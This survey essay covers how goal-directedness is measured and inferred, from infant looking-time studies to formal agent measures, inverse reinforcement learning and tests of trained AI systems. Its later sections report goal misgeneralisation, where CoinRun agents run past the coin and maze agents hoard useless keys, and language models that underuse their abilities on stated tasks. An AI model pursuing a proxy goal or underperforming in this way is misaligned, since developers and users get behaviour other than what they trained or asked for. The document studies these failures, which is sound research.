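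Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Infants of nine and 12 months looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, although the straight path should have surprised them if they had learned only how the ball moved. To check that infants didn't look longer at any jump over nothing, the researchers showed other infants a first film in which the obstacle stood behind the ball, so that the jump was unnecessary. Those infants had no reason to see the jump as a means of reaching the second ball, and their looking times did not show the same difference.

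Csibra's explanation of the results is that an observer has to fit together the action, the surroundings and the end state, and can work out any one of them from the other two by assuming that the action is efficient. The first experiment required infants to predict an action from a goal and new surroundings. In another, 12-month-olds watched a large ball chase a small one through a gap that was too narrow for the large ball, which had to go round. The film ended before the chase did, but the infants looked longer at a later film in which the small ball stopped and the large one went past it. They had apparently worked out a goal that they never saw the large ball reach. *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner and Carey, 2005) also describes evidence for the remaining inference, in which infants who see an agent jump as it passes behind a screen infer that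 the screen hides an obstacle. These three inferences are informal versions of planning, inferring a goal and recovering a world model from behaviour.

Later experiments also suggest that infants expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort and danger. In the first study of *Better Together* (2024), infants looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent chose the harder of two ways to reach its goal, and 8.1 seconds when it chose the easier one. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), Liu, Pepe and colleagues showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The infants expected it to choose the less dangerous jump. They also inferred that it preferred the goal for which it had risked the deeper trench, even though all its jumps were identical and it never fell.

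One challenge is that infants may care less about efficiency than about choice. An agent that approaches one object and ignores another seems to prefer the first, and this might be enough to suggest a goal. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) distinguished the two possibilities by showing infants an agent that took a much wider detour around a wall than necessary. The agent approached the same object as in the efficient version, so if only choice mattered, the infants should have drawn the same conclusion about its goal. The researchers concluded that nine-month-olds can reason about goals without evidence of a preference. A 2016 review, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, cites several other studies in which inefficient movement seemed to prevent infants aged seven to 12 months from seeing an action as goal-directed.

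The review also mentions that infants of six to eight months were more surprised by an inefficient reach than by an efficient one in which the arm snaked round an obstacle in a way no real arm could. They thus expected efficiency even when it required a movement that arms cannot make. An observer with this expectation might easily conclude that an agent has no goal when it only lacks the ability to act efficiently.

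Csibra argues that infants could recognise a goal by relating an action to its end state, without attributing beliefs or desires to the agent and so without taking Dennett's full intentional stance. On this view, infants look for something close to Shah's criterion, which is that the agent will do whatever best achieves the goal in its new circumstances.

But the ball in the animation had no goal. It detected nothing, and an animator had decided in advance that it would jump in one film and go straight in the next. The infants also had no evidence that it could adjust, because they had seen it in only one environment before the test. They inferred a goal from one efficient movement and then expected the ball to generalise. This shows how readily people attribute goals, and why generalisation seems a natural sign of having one. Researchers can find out whether an agent adjusts only by changing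 the environment that the agent itself has to deal with, as Tolman did when he blocked the alley.

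## Measures of goal-directedness and the inference of goals from behaviour

An infant who watches a ball jump over an obstacle seems to attribute a goal to it almost at once. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have tried to turn such judgements into calculations. Most start from Dennett's view that one may ascribe a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They disagree about whether the evidence should come only from what the system did, or also from what it would have done in other environments.

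### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable it is that a recorded path came from an agent rather than a device. A device, in their sense, is a system that one describes by a rule leading from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that one describes by a goal, on the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. If the two are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

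P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over candidates, such as all the goals the system might have or all the rules it might follow. This averaging penalises a description with many adjustable parts, because such a description spreads its probability over many paths that the system did not take.

Suppose a system has two possible moves at each step and makes 12 moves, all the best ones for reaching a lamp. The agent description allows four possible goals and an unknown rate of mistakes. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of 12 correct moves in a row is 1/13. The chance that the lamp was the goal is 1/4, so P(path | agent) is about 1/52. The device description has a separate unknown habit for each kind of situation. If the system met only one kind and made the same move every time, P(path |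 device) is 1/13, and the probability that it is an agent is 0.2. If it met four kinds three times each and always made the same move in each kind, the chance of those moves is 1/4 for each kind. P(path | device) is then (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.83. It rises because one goal replaces four unconnected habits, which is Bennett's unity condition in numerical form.

Orseau and colleagues tried the measure on paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The devices could react only to their own last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules.

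| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | agent | over 100 trillion to 1 |
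| Making 100 random moves | device | 12 to 1 |

The result for the 66-step path is encouraging, because the measure detected a goal that the system pursued rather badly. The balloon was hard to reach, so a simple device would probably not have reached it at all. The measure classifies the path that changed direction as an agent's rather than a device's only because the calculation allows occasional changes of goal. The classification of the random moves means little, since neither the agent description nor the device description fits them and the calculation has no third option.

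On this measure, a thermostat is almost exactly on the border between agent and non-agent, because its rule ("start heating if it is colder than the setting") is about as long as its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is more clearly an agent. A full description of its reactions to the board would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network can play well without searching ahead, so a system can be an agent on this measure without planning.

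The measure gives no special weight to behaviour in changed environments. If someone moved a balloon while the system was moving towards it, a turn towards the new position would favour the agent description, but the measure doesn't require this test.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that a measure based only on actual behaviour will count some lucky objects as agents. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is optimal for stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They also point out that when a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, describing its behaviour in terms of a goal can't be shorter than stating the decision. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock and can apply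 to a single decision.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse slips a quarter of the time and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, which makes left the better choice. In a separate test, the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four. Left is again better. A mouse that switches to left in both tests is adapting to what its actions do.

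Two further changes show what the mouse is adapting for. If the experimenter gives it cheese regardless of where it ends up, a mouse that wants cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it goes, it should stop responding to the position of the cheese as well. A mouse that still turned towards the cheese would be reacting to something like its smell rather than to the consequences of turning.

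The mouse has to be able to find out about each change, so the experimenter keeps the new arrangement for many trials and records the behaviour the mouse settles on. If the cheese were moved only once, without warning, almost any mouse would go the wrong way, and the experimenter would learn nothing from it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. Because of this assumption, a mouse that wanted the cheese but was too slow to learn about the ice would get the same result as the rock.

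The result also depends on which variables the experimenter records. If the experimenter doesn't record whether the mouse gets the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the goal. If a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent.

How strict this definition is depends on who may do the adapting. A thermostat meets it only if its designers count as part of the system, and a program that can no longer learn meets it only if its training process does. But if designers may do the adapting, the definition excludes very little that people make. For example, a plumber who chose the rock to fit the pipe would form an agent together with the rock.

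A more informative question is how far we have to widen the system's boundary before it passes. The mouse passes by itself after some trials, and so does Ashby's homeostat, whose switches keep moving until it finds a setting that works. The thermostat passes only if we include a firm of engineers and allow them perhaps a year. Their ability to adapt doesn't help us predict what the thermostat on the wall will do tomorrow, unless they are due to work on it by then.

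Widening the boundary does help to find out what a system's makers have made it do, perhaps unintentionally. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends online content and might learn to push users towards extreme views, because users who hold them click more predictably. One proposed safeguard is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and training then produces a different recommender. By this test, the recommender still influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

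### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to prediction, but treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They also object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables someone has labelled as the rules governing the others.

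Their measure compares a system with a range of imaginary agents that have the same goal and varying competence. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect, so that it builds in no further assumptions. These are the maximum entropy policies. If the system chooses among *n* actions at each decision D, then its goal-directedness towards a goal U is

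MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*) ) ],

where π is the system's actual policy, π′ is any of the maximum entropy policies for U, and the sum covers all the decisions. In words, it is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the system's choices than blind guessing does.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on the left or the right, each half the time, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the goal be worth 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The maximum entropy policies for this goal all have the form

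P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where a larger β means a more competent agent. The best fit is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which has β = log 2. Using natural logarithms,

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 and log(1/2) = −0.69,

so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that chose at random would score zero, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

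Scores add up over decisions, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal rather than how strongly the system pursues it. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If the goal is unknown, one can search a family of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

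They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns where an agent has to reach a goal while a wind tends to blow it towards a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured the best policy for each goal size.

| Squares that count as the goal | Score for the actual goal | Best score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
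| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success is weaker evidence when the goal is larger, because more policies would achieve it. The best policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explains it better than the actual one. In the first row, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8, because the actual goal was a possible answer. Its best score was lower, so the method may miss the best explanation even in a world of 40 squares.

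The other experiment raises a doubt about how well the measure separates competence from having a goal. A policy that chose at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual goal, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The scores are probably low because the imaginary agents vary in competence but all tend to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies were as likely to make a mistake near the cliff as anywhere else.

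MacDermott and colleagues regard changes of environment as the measure's main weakness. The score depends on the situations a system happens to spend its time in. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of a maze and get very different scores. The researchers suggest computing scores under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this for later work.

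### Comparing ways of producing a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy is likely to have arisen. One could pick a policy blindly from all possible policies. Alternatively, one could pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their measure is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | picked to suit a random reward function) / P(π | picked blindly).

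If there are 100 policies and one of them turns up in 5 per cent of the draws of reward functions, its score is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. Listing every policy is impossible in realistic cases, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate whether a policy came from a drawn reward function or was itself drawn at random. If the two origins are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the reward function, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They also describe a stricter comparison that uses reward functions that reward only a few states, because such goals require looking further ahead. They associate another variant, which would draw simple reward functions more often than complicated ones, with a definition Kosoy gave in 2023.

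In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it ever chose to stay where it was. Policies that kept moving and could reach more states looked more goal-directed. This clue is reasonable for an average goal but unreliable for a particular one. For example, a guard dog that stays at the gate all night would look aimless. Each policy also remained in the environment it was made for, so the results don't show whether a high score predicts success elsewhere.

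A later measure, designed for language models, deals with competence directly. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate a system's abilities in controlled tasks, then compare its behaviour on a larger task with the best those abilities would allow.

### Which goal does the behaviour reveal?

Even a perfect score for goal-directedness does not identify the goal. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and always rolls to the right-hand end, where there is a lamp. Someone then moves the lamp to the left.

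| What might explain the robot's behaviour | Lamp on the right | Lamp on the left |
|---|---|---|
| It aims for the right-hand wall | right | right |
| It aims for the lamp | right | left |
| It aims for the warmest spot, which is beside the lamp | right | left |
| It aims for the lamp but does not detect the move | right | right |

As long as the lamp is on the right, all four explanations fit, and the maximum entropy score is 0.69 for both the wall and the lamp. Suppose the robot still goes right after the lamp moves to the left. Calculated for the second arrangement alone, both scores are still 0.69, because going right now looks like perfect avoidance of the lamp. The scores differ only if one calculation covers both arrangements. If each occurs half the time, a robot that always goes right reaches the lamp no more often than chance, so its score for the lamp falls to zero, while its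 score for the wall remains 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can therefore detect generalisation, but only if the model includes the variation.

Moving the lamp does not separate light from warmth, so an experimenter would need a third arrangement, such as a cold lamp at one end and a heater at the other. Each test with two possible results can at best halve the number of remaining goals, so distinguishing 1,000 goals would take at least ten tests. A system that makes many different decisions in each environment can reveal more per test.

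Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's reward function by choosing its environments well. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. Many reward functions usually fit the agent's behaviour in any one environment, and Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two parts.

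They call one part of the ambiguity representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes what an agent should do in any environment. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. No experiment can exclude the possibility that the agent finds every state equally good and acts as it does for no reason.

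The other part is experimental, and more experiments can remove it. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*, and that route passes through a square *y*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also like *y*. Adding walls can force it to choose between them. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent prefers *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four. If, say, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, then *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as *x*, or about 21 per cent.

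An experimenter who could give actions any effects whatever would need remarkably few environments. The procedure begins with straight choices between pairs of states and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. The worst state emerges in the same way. For every other state *s*, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. At the value of α where its choice switches,

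R(*s*) = α R(worst) + (1 − α) R(best).

If the system switches at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the states at once, and each test halves the uncertainty. With 100 states, finding the best takes seven environments, finding the worst takes another seven, and placing all the others to within a hundredth of the scale takes seven more. Richens and colleagues use the reverse procedure to recover a world model, in which they know the goal and infer the probabilities.

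Experimenters can add walls to a maze, but they can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When they used a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They did better with several mazes. A simple way to choose them is to pick, each time, the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

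Such work aims partly to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has yet observed. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contrasts this with earlier methods, most of which aimed only to reproduce an agent's behaviour in the environments where it had already been observed.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally in the maze in front of it, which in effect means assuming that it knows the maze. Without that assumption, we may be unable to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. In the last row of the table for the robot, a robot that aims for the lamp but does not detect that the lamp has moved behaves exactly like one that aims for the wall.

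*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines the opposite case, where an observer knows the goal but has to guess the beliefs. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of making as many patients as possible healthy. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works, and how often each result occurs with each level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of the original patients had. Two models of the disease give the same predictions for the original data but different predictions for the new patients.

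| | Healthy after A | Healthy after B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model would choose B for the original patients, so the doctors could not learn which model it had by watching it treat those patients, however many cases they observed. With the second drug, an AI with one model would still choose B, while an AI with the other would switch to A.

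The paper derives limits on what such an AI might believe. Let Δ be the proportion it expects to be healthy after B minus the proportion it expects after A. In this example, Δ for the new patients could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the whole range is on one side of zero. The formulas imply that the range is 2(1 − *p*) wide, where *p* is the proportion of the original patients who already had the new level of blood pressure. Here *p* is 0.4, so the width is 1.2. If *p* were 0.95, the width would be only 0.1, and an observer could often predict what the AI would do. Observing the AI in several environments where it has learned the effects of its choices can narrow the range further.

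Small departures from the assumptions weaken the conclusion only to a limited degree. If the AI's probabilities are slightly wrong, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and that notion agrees with the doctors' at least 90 per cent of the time when their test shows a healthy patient, the limit becomes −0.64. But the AI's past behaviour rules out nothing if nobody knows how its goal relates to the doctors', or if the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what. A claim that a system "will pursue the same goal in a new environment" therefore predicts little unless it specifies what changes and what the system can learn about the change.

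These results give Dennett's argument about the thermostat a more exact form. He held that each new connection to the world leaves fewer things that a device's states could be about. In Amin and Singh's experiments, each environment E, together with the policy π that the agent follows there, leaves a set K(E, π) of reward functions that would make π optimal. After several experiments, only the functions in every set remain:

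K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ K(E₃, π₃) ∩ …

In Dennett's case, the device's own senses and abilities narrow the possible answers, while here the experimenter's choices do. More than one answer remains in both cases. Dennett's remaining alternatives are near-copies of the real world, such as Twin Earth. The remaining reward functions are rescaled copies of one another, except for one that gives the same reward everywhere.

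The medical example shows how much this narrowing depends on Dennett's starting assumption that a system believes the truths its experience has made available. An observer could otherwise explain any surprising action by a strange goal or a strange belief, but the assumption lets the observer fix the beliefs first and then look for the goal. It is reasonable when the system has had time to learn about its environment, but weakest just after a change, when generalisation is most revealing.

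### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no refinement of these methods will make goal-directedness an objective quantity. Some of their examples are weak objections to the measures. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese and random wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse reaches it whichever way it turns. The maximum entropy score is zero in both cases because every policy does equally well. A zero means that the environment provides no evidence of the goal, and observing the mouse in a maze with cheese could provide it.

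The example of two mice raises a practical problem. If each mouse chooses based on what the other is doing, neither choice comes first, and the usual causal calculation doesn't work. Game theory can sometimes handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even one mouse that sees another move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Goal-directedness is therefore hard to compute when several agents respond to one another, but this difficulty doesn't make the answer depend on who computes it.

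Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no recognisable signature in the weights, because the same goal can take so many internal forms, though they acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may partly explain the result. The tasks were easy enough to guarantee successful training, so running each network on both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

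Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from detail is much harder to answer. A tennis player who wins every match may want to win, to win by a wide margin, or to win in under two hours. For any goal that fits, one can add a further condition that has also held so far. New matches can test a particular condition, but one can always add another. The way a system recognises its goal doesn't settle the question either, since a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore hold that a measurement shows only how well a model fits. They see nothing left to measure objectively if several interpretations predict behaviour equally well, which Dennett himself allows.

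Dennett would reply that the success of a predictive strategy is an objective fact. The formal measures make this reply more precise. Once an observer has chosen the variables, the candidate goals and the range of environments, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, whoever does the calculation. Speed also depends on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. Fit between a system and a model is a relation, but relations can be objective. If the robot in the corridor followed the lamp when someone moved it, that would be a fact about the robot and not about its observers.

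The reply works less well for the choice of frame. Amin and Singh can say exactly when two reward functions are equivalent, but only for a fixed list of states. If the list doesn't distinguish Cheddar from mozzarella, no experiment will reveal a preference between them. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar point about their own measure. With a sufficiently flexible family of goals, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, the familiar problem that any behaviour maximises something. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

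The statement "this system has a goal-directedness of 0.19" is incomplete unless it also specifies the goal, the alternatives and the environments, because the number depends on all three. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measurements as useful tools if researchers stated their assumptions, but they would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. However, persistence is always towards some goal, so an observer who sees a simulated robot go round a wall can call it persistent only after forming some idea of where it was going.

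## Trained AI systems tested in altered environments

Developers choose rewards to teach an AI system a particular goal, but the system may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards in training. To find out which goal it learned, researchers change the environment so that the two goals require different behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The networks trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The trained agents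 still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, since a player heading right often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

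An agent that runs to the end might be moving right for its own sake or seeking the wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got that far, which suggests that its goal was to move right. Their training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates the expected reward in each situation and so guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, although only the part that chooses actions affects what the agent does after training.

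In another test, an agent that had been rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is an error only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards had not distinguished between the two.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as a goal. One agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned rewards only for opening chests, and it learned to collect every key it could find. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

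### Moving the coin during training

Goal misgeneralisation became much less common in CoinRun when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training. The agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large, although this no longer guaranteed a reward.

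Developers who add variation by hand have to guess which wrong goals a system might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces this problem by choosing the training levels on which the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If the best possible agent would score 10 on a level with the coin halfway along, and an agent that runs past the coin scores 0, the regret is 10, so the method gives the agent more practice on such levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores instead can fail, because some levels are so hard that even the best agent would score almost nothing, and practising on those would teach the agent little about the coin.

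### A wrong goal or a lost ability

A system that fails in a changed environment may have competently pursued another goal, or it may have lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases using Orseau and colleagues' calculation of whether a path came from an agent or a device. If the reward is low but the path looks like an agent's, the system has misgeneralised its goal. If the path looks like a device's, the system's competence has failed to generalise.

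They checked the definition on paths that they wrote themselves, in a grid of 400 squares.

| What the path does | Outcome | Probability that it is an agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | goal kept | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | competence kept, with another goal | 99.99% |
| Wanders from a new starting point unless it meets the route it knows | competence lost | 7% |

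The calculation separates the cases well when the possible goals are squares on a grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible. In CoinRun, they relied instead on the fact that the agents kept getting past the obstacles.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a clear example of lost competence. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each ride into a list of directions, such as north or east, through a map of 4,580 intersections. They trained neural networks to predict the next direction. When a network trained on the shortest routes was given pairs of places it had not seen together, 99 per cent of its routes were possible and 97 per cent were the shortest available.

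At each step, the researchers then had a small chance of replacing the network's chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. They did the same to a network trained on random walks through the city.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
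| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes used in training averaged about 38 directions, so a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn at each step would disturb about a third of rides. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route. The streets had not changed, so the network only had to continue from a place off its intended route. This is an easier test than a new environment because it is closer to a new starting point, but the network still failed it.

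Vafa and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor world model. If two routes lead to the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. On a test of this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Yet this network handled detours very well. Its training routes included many unlikely places, which was apparently enough for it to recover from most wrong turns without a coherent map.

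*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harsher version of the test. Three times in four, the network was forced to take the legal move it rated least likely, provided the destination remained within reach. Over 10,000 rides, it stopped at the right place 64 per cent of the time and made an illegal move 26 per cent of the time. On the remaining rides, every move was legal but the network stopped somewhere else, as if it had arrived. Repeated forcing also weakened the network's internal record of its position, so on these rides it may have lost track of where it was rather than pursued a different goal.

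### How much of its ability a language model uses

A user can state a goal to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve such a goal. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

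In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set of up to five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose, for illustration, that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17.5 and the model's actual towers 17. The model's score is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A perfect builder might average 18, but the model does not lose marks for measuring badly if it measures as well as it can.

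Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking any more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

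In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height, while each action had a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a random one and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. No model did this perfectly, but the same two models scored very highly because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect at building an arrangement it was given, but did no better than the others on the full task.

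The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. The order was broadly similar on a simple test of persistence, which measured how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not perform as well as its abilities allowed.

The claim about generalisation has lacked an estimate of competence that does not come from the test itself, and this measure provides one. The estimate depends on the model understanding how to combine the steps and trying harder at a short task than at a long one. A low score shows only that the model is not fully pursuing the stated goal. It may be pursuing another goal, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and careful measuring takes time. In their gridworld study, Arghal and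 colleagues similarly check a model's basic abilities before they alter its surroundings.

All eight models are now well behind the best available, so their scores provide little evidence about current systems. A test of current systems would also need harder tasks, because it can show whether a model uses its full abilities only if the tasks require them.

### Games without instructions

Everitt and colleagues told each model what to build, but in the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to discover the aim. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player receives no instructions and has to explore, using what it sees to form a model that can predict what will happen next. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds planning, memory and "goal acquisition" to the abilities the games should test.

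A 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 had six games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that each game had between eight and ten levels, and every level introduced new mechanics. Players scored by completing levels, and the number of actions they took decided ties. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a plan for the full version to have more than 1,000 levels in over 150 environments.

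A player who has worked out the aim on the first level may have to achieve it on the second, where actions have different effects. The second level is then a fully new environment, unlike the forced turns in Manhattan. Counting actions also matters because a player with unlimited time could solve some games by trying things until something worked, as Ashby's homeostat would.

A low score on such a benchmark may not last. The first version of ARC-AGI used fixed puzzles instead of games, and most AI systems scored below 20 per cent on it for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. In 2024, a competition winner reached 55.5 per cent.

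The early scores reflected a limit of the AI systems of the time, not a more fundamental inability to work out an unfamiliar rule. Similarly, a system may fail one of the games because it is poor at exploring or remembering, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it would pursue the aim once it had found it.

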